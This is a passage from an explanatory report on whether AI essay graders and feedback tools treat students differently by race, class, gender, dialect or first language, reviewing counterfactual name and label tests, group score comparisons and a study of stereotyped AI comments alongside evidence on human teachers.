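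The researchers estimated that the study had at most a 49% chance of detecting effects of the size it found, so it could easily have missed real differences, and the ones it did find may be exaggerated. The children's answers were all correct, which left little to criticise, so the experiment tested praise rather than withheld criticism.

*Written Feedback as a Window into Teachers' Mindset Beliefs in Elementary Mathematics*, presented at a conference in April 2026, examined written comments from 541 teachers. Each saw a child's maths work with a randomly chosen photograph of a Black or White boy or girl. Most teachers wrote growth-oriented comments, which treat ability as something that can improve, and few wrote anything implying that ability is fixed. Black girls received the fewest growth-oriented comments and the largest number of neutral ones. Black and White boys received more growth-oriented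 comments. The researchers describe the differences as subtle, and their abstract gives no figures.

The result for Black girls, if it holds up, differs from positive feedback bias because their comments were blander, not warmer. It would also mean that an average over all Black students can mislead, since it hides the difference between boys and girls. Fixed-ability comments were rare, which suggests that teachers seldom write to a child in the openly discouraging way that Rattan and colleagues tested.

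Other evidence is mixed. Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pollard, in which students' race was unrelated to teachers' grades or feedback in maths, and a 2007 review by Tenenbaum and Ruck. The review found that teachers directed slightly more encouragement and questions to White students than to Black and Latino students, and about equal amounts of negative speech. It doesn't contradict the experiments on identical essays, because it included ordinary classroom talk, where students also differ in what they say and do. But it does mean that teachers don't give minority students extra praise in every setting.

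### The pattern to look for in AI comments

An AI grader could learn to write comments like these, without any fear of seeming prejudiced, from text in which people comment this way or from training that rewards gentleness when a student's identity comes up. Whatever the cause, the human studies suggest specific differences to look for in a counterfactual test of AI comments.

| Feature | Difference to look for | Human evidence |
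|---|---|---|
| Amount of praise | More compliments for minority students, either specific or empty | Harber; Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues |
| Amount of criticism | Fewer faults mentioned, even if praise and scores are equal | Croft |
| Level of criticism | Same grammar corrections, but fewer remarks on argument and content | Harber |
| Tone | Warmer, blander or more belittling wording, whatever the number of compliments | Reeves and colleagues; the 2026 photograph study |
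| Assumptions about ability | More consolation, easier next tasks or lower expectations | Rattan and colleagues; Garcia Coppersmith and colleagues |

Weak essays are the most promising place to look for missing criticism because they contain the most to criticise. Harsher comments for minority students would also be feedback bias. Teachers can offer criticism without simply being harsher by giving "wise feedback", which combines criticism with high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them. A University of Southern California experiment tested this approach on teachers in 2026.

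## Do AI scores change when only the student's stated identity changes?

Experiments that put random names on exam scripts are easy to repeat with an AI grader. These counterfactual tests don't require recruiting teachers, and the same model can mark the same essay hundreds of times under different names or labels, each time in a fresh conversation. In the tests so far, stating a student's race has rarely lowered the score and has sometimes raised it. Signs of poverty lowered scores in some older models, and names changed scores very little on average in the newest ones.

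### Race, class and school type

In an early test, Warr, Oster and Isaac (2024) gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical passages of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Passages scored higher when the writer's race was stated than when it wasn't, but scores for "Black" and "White" writers did not differ significantly. *BAIS*, a blog post by Mishra (2023), an education researcher who has worked on similar tests, reports that writers described as low-income or attending public schools scored well below those described as affluent students at elite private schools.

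Warr and colleagues interpret this as hidden racial bias, because income and school type are related to race in the United States. But the evidence doesn't establish racial bias, because a model that marked down poor students of every race would produce the same scores. Such marking would be unfair but not racially biased.

ChatGPT was also more likely to show bias when the descriptions changed within a single chat, where it received a passage it had already scored, now with a different school attached. Warr and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to infer what the user wanted, and a user who resends a passage with only the school changed does seem to be asking what difference the school makes. Some of the gap may therefore come from how the test was run.

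Teachers create a milder version of this situation when they paste a whole class's essays into one chat. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026) found that when LLMs graded graduate students' software engineering reports, earlier marking in a conversation biased later marks. It recommends a separate session for each submission. In India, teachers relied on caste most when they marked their first scripts, whereas ChatGPT's bias was weaker when each script had its own chat.

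### Signs of class in the work itself

Maths leaves a grader less room for judgement than an essay, so any bias there would be more surprising. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, presented at a conference in April 2026, tested for it with two versions of the same six maths answers. In one version, a mother buys organic quinoa at Whole Foods, an upmarket US grocer, and in the other she buys rice for the same price at Dollar General, a discount chain. The richer version also mentions a Tesla and violin recitals, while the poorer one mentions a pickup truck and a quinceañera, a Latin American girl's fifteenth-birthday celebration. Eight LLMs marked each version 30 times. Four of the six answers were right, so both versions deserved 67%.

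Five of the eight models missed the errors and gave every copy full marks, so their scores can't show whether they penalise errors differently depending on the student. Of the other three, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the poorer student's copy about 10 points less than the richer student's, and GPT-4 Turbo gave it about 2 points less. GPT-4o mini gave it 1 point more, which could easily be chance. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

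The two versions may differ in more than class. In the sample problem printed in the abstract, the answer is $23.03 in the richer version and $23.0 in the poorer one. If the models received these answers, they had a legitimate reason to deduct points. The quinceañera signals ethnicity as well as class.

The 3.45 SD gap that the abstract reports for Gemini can't be compared directly with the much smaller gaps in the experiments on teachers, because the SDs measure different things. Gemini's SD is the spread of its repeated marks on one piece of work, which is narrow because the model gives nearly the same mark each time. The SD in the teacher experiments is the spread of marks across students. On an exam where that spread is 20 marks, a 10-point penalty would be half an SD, which is still large.

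Mishra (2024) describes a similar test in which a passage supposedly by a 7th-grader mentioned either classical music or rap. Five models from 2024 gave 100 replies each. All five scored the classical version higher, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100, but only GPT-4 Turbo's 1.7-point gap was statistically significant. ChatGPT 3.5's 2.2-point gap wasn't significant because its scores varied more from run to run. If the music made no difference, all five gaps would point the same way about one time in 16, so their agreement is weak evidence of a small bias. In a follow-up post, *Racist or just biased?* (2024), Mishra acknowledges that the team's conclusion that AI is racist may partly reflect confirmation bias.

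### One word, one run

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026), a meta-analysis of 890 results on short-answer scoring, gives a much starker example. Hardy asked ChatGPT to score a third-grader's story about an astronaut from 0 to 2 for spelling, punctuation and grammar, once describing the writer as a "White" student and once as a "Black" student. The story got 1 with the first description and 0 with the second, and ChatGPT's comments mentioned "several" errors for the White student and "numerous" errors for the Black student.

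Hardy ran each version once, on 1 May 2024, with whatever model ChatGPT offered by default. He says the example demonstrates how easy it is to elicit bias, but the paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that LLMs "demonstrate racial discrimination", which this example can't support.

LLMs usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different scores. Suppose ChatGPT ignores the label and gives this story a 0 half the time and a 1 half the time. The two versions would then get different scores in half of all tests, and the White student would get the higher score in a quarter of them. In another of Hardy's experiments, adding up to two spaces before or after a prompt produced very different documents, which makes chance a more plausible explanation for the different scores.

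Hardy replies that a teacher may also generate only one response, and he is right that the student is then left with that result. But this random variation harms students of every group equally. To show bias, a researcher has to repeat the test until the random differences average out and still find a gap.

### When a description raises the score

Two larger tests, on models from 2024 and 2025, found that identity information raised scores. *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* used short personal writing by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored each text out of 100 in May 2025, with and without a description of the writer. Including the description raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Adding a rubric to the prompt lowered scores, and when the prompt included both, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

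The researchers call this "fairness inflation" and suggest that newer models overcorrect in favour of marginalised students. Their figures support a general inflation of scores better than favouritism towards those students. White students gained 1.7 points, about the same as Hispanic students (1.8), while mixed-race students and transgender and gender-diverse students gained 2.2 each. The changes for Black and Asian students were not statistically significant, but these students may still have gained as much, because a gain of the same size is less likely to reach significance in a small group.

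The design couldn't isolate the effect of race anyway. Each text kept one description, so the models never scored the same text as both a Black student's and a White student's work. The researchers also had to invent the students' social class and religion, and about four in five of the writers were LGBQ+, so few descriptions differed only in race.

*Feedback or Filtering?* used the same 652 texts and added Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which had the largest rise, with an effect size of 1.01. The models' explanations also focused more on grammar and structure and less on emotional insight.

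The rise resembles what Warr and colleagues found with ChatGPT 3.5, where stating any race raised the score. LLMs may grade more leniently when a description makes an essay seem like the work of a particular young person. Comparing a labelled essay with an unlabelled one is a poor test of racial bias, because it could show a bonus for Black students that White students also get.

### Names on current models

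*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) is the most precise test of names on current models. In October 2026, Popov asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He had written all four, including a sample answer to an economics exam question and an assignment for a teaching certificate. Only the filename in the prompt changed, for example from "Document_from_Sergey" to "Document_from_Chen". Each model marked each document 152 times under each of six filenames, for a total of 10,944 marks.

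On average, GPT-6.1 Sol gave Chen and Sergey the same marks, while Claude and Gemini gave Chen about 0.05 points less than Sergey, or half a mark out of 100. The gaps on single documents were much larger, and in both directions. Gemini gave Chen 0.35 less for a book extract and 0.24 more for the exam answer. Claude gave Chen 0.28 less for a piece about junior chess in Wales and 0.22 more for the exam answer. In a second study, with 90 texts written by LLMs, Popov again found that the effect of a label depended heavily on the document.

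In Popov's data, random variation could be mistaken for bias. When Claude marked the same document under the same filename, 95% of its marks fell between 0.52 below and 0.72 above the average. Two marks could easily differ by half a point, ten times the average gap between the names Chen and Sergey. In a test that ran each name only once, Chen would score higher almost as often as Sergey.

Repeating the marking solves that problem, but not the problem of testing too few documents. Even after a thousand runs, a researcher who tested Gemini only on the book extract would find a penalty for Chen, and one who used only the exam answer would find a bonus. The maths study and the music test each rely on one pair of texts, so their results could be misleading in the same way.

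The test is a limited guide to marking in schools. None of the documents was by a school pupil, and "Sergey" is also a foreign name in Britain, so the test does not compare a minority with a majority. In a small check with Claude, uploading the file instead of pasting the text changed both the marks and the effect of the label.

Researchers have run more name tests on hiring than on marking. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes earlier tests in which hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants, and others in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White female-sounding names across 750,000 prompts. In a newer study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on job, loan and medical triage applications and planned 36 comparisons in advance. About two of the 36 would look significant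 by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and none remained significant after they corrected for this. The ratings were precise enough to detect average gaps of a few hundredths of a point, so a lack of data doesn't explain the null result.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in similar decisions, reports that 4 of 34 results survived the same kind of correction. It also warns against directly comparing the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of several groups with the gap between two groups picked in advance. The first gap is usually wider even if the scores are pure noise, so the comparison makes noise look like bias.

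### Why labels usually matter more than names

A label such as "low-income" identifies a student's group more directly than a name does. Including a label also implies that the user thinks the information is relevant. The evidence fits this explanation only loosely, because the tests of labels used different models and tasks from the tests of names.

*Justice in Judgment* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison, although it concerns research papers, not schoolwork. The researchers changed the author details on identical papers and asked LLMs to rate them. Gemini 2.0 tended to give higher ratings to male names and GPT-4o to female names. Status had a more consistent effect, as models seldom rated a paper higher when told its author was an undergraduate than when told the author was a senior researcher. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly tests whether scores differ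 with writing style, but it cites similar instability in how LLMs select students, with the size and even the direction of bias changing between model versions.

Names may matter more when there is little other information. *Name of Thrones* (2025) found that LLMs asked to predict students' scores and potential ranked them differently by name, giving some groups lower evaluations and others inflated expectations. The French teachers similarly gave the same grades under both kinds of name but discriminated when they judged potential.

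### Are the same groups marked down, and by as much?

| Cue | Human graders | AI graders |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic or caste name | Usually 0 to 0.10 SD lower; 0.06 SD higher in Australia | "Chen" 0 to 0.05 points out of 10 lower on average; higher on some documents |
| Stated race | Mostly tested through names | No Black–White gap in ChatGPT 3.5 |
| Signs of poverty | About 0.8 points out of 10 lower on weak work in Britain | 2 and 10 points out of 100 lower in two of eight models; lower in ChatGPT 3.5 |
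| Gender | No effect of names in India or Australia | Direction varied by model on research papers |

Popov's average gap is at the low end of the human range. On the Australian exams, 1.14 marks equaled 0.06 SD, so half a mark would equal less than 0.03 SD. The gap might matter somewhat more among AI scores because they bunch in the middle, where a small difference moves a student past more classmates.

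The comparison is harder to make for Black students in the United States. In an experiment by David Quinn, described by The Hechinger Report, teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate a piece of writing at or above grade level when they thought the child was White rather than Black. Popov's filenames included no name typical of Black Americans. ChatGPT 3.5 gave similar scores to writers labeled "Black" and "White", but a developer can train a model to treat those labels alike without changing how it responds to less obvious signs of race.

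AI and human graders look most alike in how they treat social class. In the British experiment, teachers marked down weak work when they thought the boy was poor, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's 10-point class penalty on flawed maths is about the same size. If that result holds up, the model reproduced both the direction and the size of a human bias. But the result comes from one pair of maths samples and a model from early 2025.

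## Do AI graders score groups unfairly from the writing alone?

When researchers compare AI and human scores on essays without names or labels, they usually find gaps between groups of students. Most of these gaps are small, and their direction changes from one system to another. Penalties for informal or second-language phrasing can be much larger, but the evidence for this comes from a small experiment on two older models. It is hard to say how much of this is unfair, because the human scores may be biased too.

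### How writing can stand in for a label

A grader can treat groups differently by reacting only to the text, for example by taking off marks when English learners leave out "a" or "the". It could also infer the writer's background, and its associations with that group could then affect how it judges the rest of the essay, including the argument. Adding the missing words would restore the marks if the grader only reacts to those errors, but might not if it has inferred the writer's background from other signs.

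Some of the reaction to dialect may come from how developers train chatbots. They often train a reward model on people's preferences to score possible replies, then train the chatbot to write replies that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models treat paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The reward models were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts the lower score. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could show the same preference when grading.

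Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji tested ten open-weight LLMs for dialect bias more directly, as Dalhousie News reported in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English, including African American Vernacular English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models then judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated the dialects with different stereotypes. Neither experiment involved marking, and choosing a roommate leaves more room for stereotypes than applying a rubric does.

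Race seems harder for a model to infer from an essay than first language. Badola, Zhang and Li found in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-generated Texts* that LLMs struggle to predict race accurately. So if an AI grader scores racial groups differently without being told the writers' race, it is more likely to be reacting to the writing than guessing race.

### GPT-4o and Asian American writers

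The best-known group comparison comes from ETS, a large US testing organisation. In *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, Johnson and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4o score school essays from the PERSUADE corpus using the same rubric as the human raters, but with no marked examples. The Hechinger Report described a June 2024 draft of the paper, whose figures may differ slightly from the published ones.

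In the draft, GPT-4o gave 13,121 essays an average of 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from the human raters. Essays by Asian American students averaged 4.3 from the human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, a gap of about 1.1 points. The gap for White, Black and Hispanic students was about 0.9. Relative to the human raters, GPT-4o therefore penalized Asian American students by about a quarter of a point more than the other groups, although it was not given any student's race.

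Johnson and Zhang could not explain the penalty, but the bunching of AI scores in the middle of the scale would produce a similar one. Asian American students wrote the strongest essays in the collection, and GPT-4o gave only three sixes, the top mark, while humans gave 732. Asian American students averaged 0.6 points above the overall average on the human scores but 0.4 above it on GPT-4o's. The open-weight models that Rangel and Davalos tested bunched scores much more tightly, so a grader like them would have lowered Asian American students' scores further, even if it responded only to the quality of their essays.

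Bunching doesn't explain the whole pattern. It should have lowered scores less for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, because human raters had given Black and Hispanic students lower scores on average. Instead, their scores fell about as much. A reader who commented on the article calculated that GPT-4o's scores were about 73% of the human scores for Black and Hispanic students, 75% for Asian American students and 77% for White students.

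Marked examples don't necessarily stop an AI grader from bunching its scores near the average. For *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, The Learning Agency, an education consultancy, gave ChatGPT a sample essay for each score and told it what percentage of essays had received each one. ChatGPT still kept its scores close to the average, although the analysis describes demographic bias as minimal.

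Older systems have erred in the opposite direction. The Hechinger Report cites a 2012 study in which e-rater, an ETS scoring program, inflated the scores of test-takers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, perhaps because some had memorised well-structured paragraphs. In a 2021 coding competition, a grader that used the language model BERT also scored Asian Americans' answers higher than humans did. These results don't show a general AI bias against Asian students, and a school can't assume that one grader's errors will resemble another's.

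### What a trained grader learns

In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) tested a trained grader by comparing students whose essays had earned the same human score, which accounts for bunching. They worked at the testing company Cambium Assessment and fine-tuned XLNet, a 2019 language model, on about 12,400 PERSUADE essays. On 10,356 other essays, the model agreed with the human scores (QWK of 0.864) more closely than two human raters agree with each other.

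Among essays with the same human score, XLNet scored girls 0.06 SD higher than boys and Black students 0.07 SD lower than White students. The human scores had gaps in the same directions, so XLNet slightly widened them. It scored students from low-income families and English learners each about 0.10 SD lower than their classmates, but these differences were not statistically significant. It scored Asian American students an estimated 0.07 SD higher than White students, whereas GPT-4o had marked them down on essays from the same corpus.

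Even a perfectly fair grader could produce gaps of this size because human scores are partly luck, the same problem Bredtmann and colleagues raised about test scores. Suppose 85% of the variation in human scores reflects real quality, and one group's average is half an SD below another's. A grader that judged every essay perfectly would then appear to penalise the lower-scoring group by 15% of half an SD, or 0.075 SD. Kwako and Ormerod's result is therefore compatible with either a small bias or none.

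Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether the grader, XLNet, held information about who the students were. XLNet turns each essay into a list of numbers, and a final layer converts the list into a score. They replaced that layer with a new one, kept the rest of the model fixed, and trained the new layer to predict the writer's group from the same numbers. If it predicts the group well, the numbers used for scoring must contain information related to identity.

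For nearly every group and topic, the new layer's predictions were little better than chance. The exception was English learners writing about distance learning, where its agreement with the students' real status reached 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even there, the test can't show that XLNet used the information when scoring. The numbers also reflect essay quality, so the new layer could partly be predicting that weaker essays came from English learners.

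*Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) tested another trained grader and reports larger gaps between groups than the grader's developers had expected. The developers were particularly concerned about English learners. The gaps seemed to shrink when the grader also received notes marking the parts of each argument and the language errors.

### When GPT-4o recognises an English learner

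Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's guesses about writers were related to its scoring. They asked it to infer each writer's gender and first-language background, then had it score the same essays in separate sessions, using a prompt that didn't mention identity. They compared its scoring errors on the essays where it had guessed correctly with its errors on the rest.

Gender made little difference. GPT-4o's scores were closer to human scores overall when it correctly identified a writer's first-language background (a QWK of 0.633, against 0.485 when it didn't), but not for English learners. According to the regression estimates, its average error for non-native writers was about 0.7 points when it recognised them as non-native and 0.4 when it didn't. For native writers, the average error was 0.3 when it recognised them as native and 0.5 when it didn't.

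GPT-4o may have inferred a writer's background and then marked differently, but a simpler explanation is that it penalises language mistakes differently from human raters. The non-native writers it recognised were presumably those whose English was most visibly non-native, so the scores would differ most on their essays even if GPT-4o inferred nothing about the writer while scoring. The evidence also depends heavily on one topic, because 374 of the 561 non-native writers wrote about distance learning. The effect was reversed for essays on compulsory extracurricular activities.

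The direction of the errors is also unclear. Some estimates are negative, so the sign must show whether a score was too high or too low, but the paper doesn't explain which sign means which. GPT-4o may have scored the English learners it recognised too low or too high.

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared newer chatbots with a modern version of Project Essay Grade on 541 essays by US third- and fourth-graders. Project Essay Grade's errors were about 0.7 points larger for English learners than for other students, on a scale from 6 to 30. The errors of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 did not differ significantly in size between the two groups. English-learner status explained only an additional 1% to 2% of the variation in the chatbots' errors after controlling for the human score.

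All four systems still agreed less with human raters on English learners' essays. For GPT-4o, the QWK was 0.67 for English learners and 0.74 for other students. English learners' scores are therefore more likely to be wrong, which is a disadvantage even if the errors are too generous as often as they are too harsh. Earlier evidence on chatbots is also fairly reassuring. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT-4 on short essays that found no significant bias by gender or first language.

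### First language on an English test

Everyone who takes TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, writes in a second language, so its essays allow comparisons among learners. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 others, 1,100 from native speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data includes only each essay's score band (low, medium or high), not its exact human score.

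Within every band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on a five-point scale than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It placed 52% of the European group's low-band essays in a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. In the high band, it agreed with the human raters on 86% of German speakers' essays and 52% of Japanese speakers'.

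The model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it, although the two groups had written almost the same number of training essays. The mix of languages in the training essays therefore doesn't explain the difference.

Gayed leaves open whether the model is biased towards features of European speakers' English or the European speakers' essays are really better than others in the same band. The second explanation fits the data well. If a group has many strong writers, its medium-band essays will tend to be near the top of that band, and a good grader will score them higher.

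The model tended to score language groups more generously when a larger share of their essays was in the high band (a rank correlation of about 0.96 across the 11 languages). German speakers had the largest share, at 61%, and got the largest bonus. Hindi speakers had the second-largest, at 58%, and got the third-largest bonus, although Hindi is not a European language. Italian speakers, at 28%, got no bonus. A bias towards fluent-sounding English could produce a similar ranking, however, and only the exact human scores, which the public data leaves out, could show whether it did.

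### Penalties for informal and second-language phrasing

Comparing groups' scores can't separate the effect of students' writing style from the effect of their content. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* tries to separate the two by changing only the style. The researchers wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in maths, programming and essay writing. They made three altered versions of each answer, 180 in total: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with phrasing typical of non-native speakers.

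Two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked everything from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge only content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. On essays, they did so anyway:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

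In programming, the penalties were almost zero. In maths, the only significant penalty was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing. A model can check that *x* = 4 however a student phrases it, but it has to use judgement to assess the strength of an argument.

The essay penalties were very consistent, with Llama taking about two points off almost every informal version. But each figure comes from only 20 essays, all written by the researchers, who also decided what non-native phrasing looks like. No human graders marked the altered versions, and they might also have taken points off even if told to ignore style, because rewriting an argument in slang can make it vaguer or less persuasive. Both models date from 2024, and their scores correlated only weakly with the researchers' own (0.32 and 0.34).

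Newer models may react less to second-language phrasing, at least in academic writing. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash by having them review research papers in versions that differed only in wording. Differences between native-style and non-native-style versions were not significant. The method did detect a preference for native-style writing in simulated biased reviewers, so it wasn't simply too weak to find one.

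The reviewers generally scored versions with confident wording higher than hesitant ones, and adding hedges to confident versions lowered their scores. If some groups of students hedge more than others, a grader with the same preference would mark those groups down for it.

A scoring system can also be designed to leave out style. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested one that uses GPT-5-series models to score short answers about workplace and study dilemmas, on a test where writing quality isn't supposed to count. The models check each answer for specific content, such as suggestions for resolving a conflict. A simple statistical formula then turns the results into a score from 1 to 5, using weights based on human raters' scores.

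Walsh and Ivan randomly altered up to half of the characters in 545 answers. Altering 30%, which makes a sentence barely legible, lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. They also had GPT-5 mini rewrite the answers in simpler or more complex English, and they describe the effects as very small or negligible for differences in complexity of up to about six school grades.

Across the full range, though, the average score rose from 2.89 for the simplest English to 3.22 for the most complex, a gap of more than a quarter of a standard deviation. Random typos are also quite different from dialect or second-language phrasing, which follows patterns that a model can associate with groups of people. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Their result shows that a grader can largely ignore spelling when the task calls for it, but it doesn't show that a teacher's chatbot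 will.

### A certification exam with little sign of bias

Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues (2026) carried out one of the broadest checks in *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification*, using a French exam that people take for purposes such as citizenship and immigration to Canada. They trained eight types of grader on 27,683 essays by people who together used more than 164 languages in daily life. Across the whole collection, they found no bias by language, gender or type of task.

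Small biases by language and task appeared among the 791 essays that two human raters had scored two levels apart. These essays are hard to score, and human scores are least reliable on them, so it is difficult to tell whether the AI graders or the human raters were wrong. The researchers then tested the AI graders on 961 essays that at least nine people had each rated, and found no bias. The best AI grader was closer to the raters' consensus than individual human raters were.

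One of the researchers works for the organisation that runs the exam, but the size of the study and the many raters per essay make this the strongest null result so far. It applies to second-language exams, where raters are supposed to judge fluency. A history teacher's chatbot that compares English learners with native speakers is doing a different task.

Wilkens and colleagues also found errors on individual essays, which group averages can hide when few candidates are affected. One candidate wrote *mont sanc* for *mon sac* ("my bag"), and the grader gave the lowest level to an essay that humans had placed two levels higher for its fluency and sentence structure. Another wrote *è* for *e* throughout, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or an eye condition. A native speaker could easily read the essay, but the grader could not handle it.

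### When the human scores are biased too

All the group comparisons treat human scores as the correct answer. *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* (2026) proposes a rule that no group should receive systematically higher or lower scores from the AI than from human raters. If the raters are biased, an AI grader can satisfy this rule only by reproducing their bias.

Suppose that two groups of students write equally good essays, and that researchers check how an AI grader scores the second group relative to human raters:

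| Human raters' treatment of the second group | AI grader's treatment | Measured gap (AI minus human) | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Takes off half a point | −0.5 | AI bias |
| Add half a point | Fair | −0.5 | AI bias |
| Take off half a point | Takes off half a point | 0 | Fairness |
| Take off half a point | Fair | +0.5 | AI favouritism |

The first two rows produce the same number, although the AI grader is biased in one and fair in the other. GPT-4o's extra penalty for Asian American students could therefore reflect bias in GPT-4o, or human raters may have been a little generous to them. The PERSUADE raters didn't see students' names, so favouritism based on race is unlikely, but they may have over-rewarded something common in these students' essays. Kwako and Ormerod also acknowledge that XLNet may be fairer than the human raters where their scores differ.

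Adding more raters helps only in part. With nine or more per essay, one rater's error has little effect on the average, but if they all mark down the same dialect, averaging doesn't reduce the penalty. Human raters do react to surface features. Walsh and Ivan cite a study in which spelling errors changed the scores that trained raters gave. Kwako and Ormerod point out that separating bias from real differences in writing requires a set of questions already known to be unbiased, and they knew of no public collection that includes one.

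Experiments that change only an essay's style avoid the problem, as other counterfactual tests do. They can show that a grader penalises informal language, but not whether the penalty is unfair. The grader is following the rubric if the rubric rewards formal English, but the same deduction would be score bias in an essay about the causes of a war if the rubric covers only the history.

Researchers could also compare essay scores with other measures, such as later coursework. If human raters undervalue English learners' writing, those students should do better on these measures than their essay scores predict. An AI grader that gave them higher essay scores and predicted their later work more accurately would be correcting the human raters. This test requires later marks that are free of the same bias, and marks from teachers who know their students may not be.

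## Do AI comments and tutoring change with the student's identity?

When researchers tell a chatbot who wrote an essay, its comments change. Some changes resemble the extra praise and withheld criticism in the experiments on people, while others are stereotypes those experiments did not report. AI tutoring also changes with the student's identity, but the newest test of tutors in conversation doesn't show which students are worse off.

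### Identical essays, different descriptions

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) gives the full results of the Stanford study that Sparks reported. The study used 600 persuasive essays by eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) from the PERSUADE corpus. Half were letters to a principal about compulsory community service, and half argued that a face-like hill on Mars is a natural landform. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B each commented on every essay.

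The basic prompt told the model to act as a middle-school English teacher and comment on particular passages to help the student revise. The researchers then ran the prompt 12 more times per essay, each time adding one sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American." Across four models, this produced 31,200 sets of comments. Because only the added sentence varied, this is a counterfactual test, applied to comments instead of scores.

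The researchers looked for words that were unusually common under one description compared with another. They compared each minority group with White students, girls with boys, and low-achieving or unmotivated students with high-achieving or motivated ones. For English learners and students with learning disabilities, they used the prompt with no description as the comparison.

| Description of the student | Words the comments used more | Words the comments used less |
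|---|---|---|
| Black | great, excellent, powerful, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar |
| Hispanic | English, vocabulary, cultural, family | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument |
| Asian | academic, respect, polished, culture | evidence, claim, vague, confusing |
| Female | love, wonderful, empathy, we | claim, data, explain, specific |
| English learner | spelling, verb, apostrophe, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument |
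| Learning disability | let's, easier, shorter, simpler | argument, analysis, reasoning, specific |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, great, interesting | structure, clarity, academic, nuanced |
| Low-achieving | spelling, error, unclear, should | compelling, potential, nuanced, consider |

Some comments were openly stereotyped. GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested that a student described as Black write about how community service could "empower you and your peers as young Black leaders". GPT-4o told a student described as Asian to capitalise "I" in order "to show self-respect and attention to detail". GPT-3.5 Turbo used the phrase "girls like us" in a comment to a student described as female.

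Students described as White were more often told to avoid the first person and support their claims with evidence, while students described as Black were encouraged to add personal experience. The advice to White students is probably more useful for an essay about a hill on Mars.

### How large were the changes?

To measure the changes, Tan and colleagues listed the 20 most distinctive words for each student description and calculated what share of the words in the comments came from each list, ignoring common words and words about the essay topic. The share from the English-learner list was 4.9% when the student had no description and 8.7% when the student was described as an English learner. The share rose from 1.0% to 2.9% for the "Black" list and from 5.8% to 10.1% for the "unmotivated" list when the student was described that way. The change was smallest for gender, with a rise from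 6.1% to 6.7% for girls.

The researchers chose words that were more common under each description and then counted them in the same comments, which largely determined the direction of these changes. The sizes are more informative. Describing the student as White also raised the share of words from the "Black" list, by about a third of a percentage point, so part of the effect comes from mentioning race at all.

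Without any description of the student, the comments were fairly corrective, with 10.6% of the words coming from the low-achievement list. Calling the student low-achieving raised the share to 13.0%, and calling the student high-achieving lowered it to 6.4%, so the comments for an unlabelled student were closer to those for a low achiever. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the ordinary comments were rather discouraging.

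The results for learning needs and motivation were more consistent across the two assignments than those for race and gender. When the researchers analysed the assignments separately, 63% to 72% of the top words for learning needs and motivation were the same in both, compared with only 24% to 38% for race and gender. Many of the words that didn't match were near-synonyms, but a teacher can't assume that a model will treat Black students the same way on every assignment.

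The prompt may also have enlarged the effect. It asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and then described the student, which implies that the description should matter. Word counts also don't measure how many faults the comments missed. Croft measured how much of the text evaluators marked as needing work, but Tan and colleagues have no equivalent figure.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only four models, two assignments from one collection, and one characteristic at a time, using US categories and stereotypes. All four models date from 2024 or earlier. They argue that bigger models won't fix the problem on their own, because developers haven't specified how a model should respond to different students.

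### Names have weaker effects

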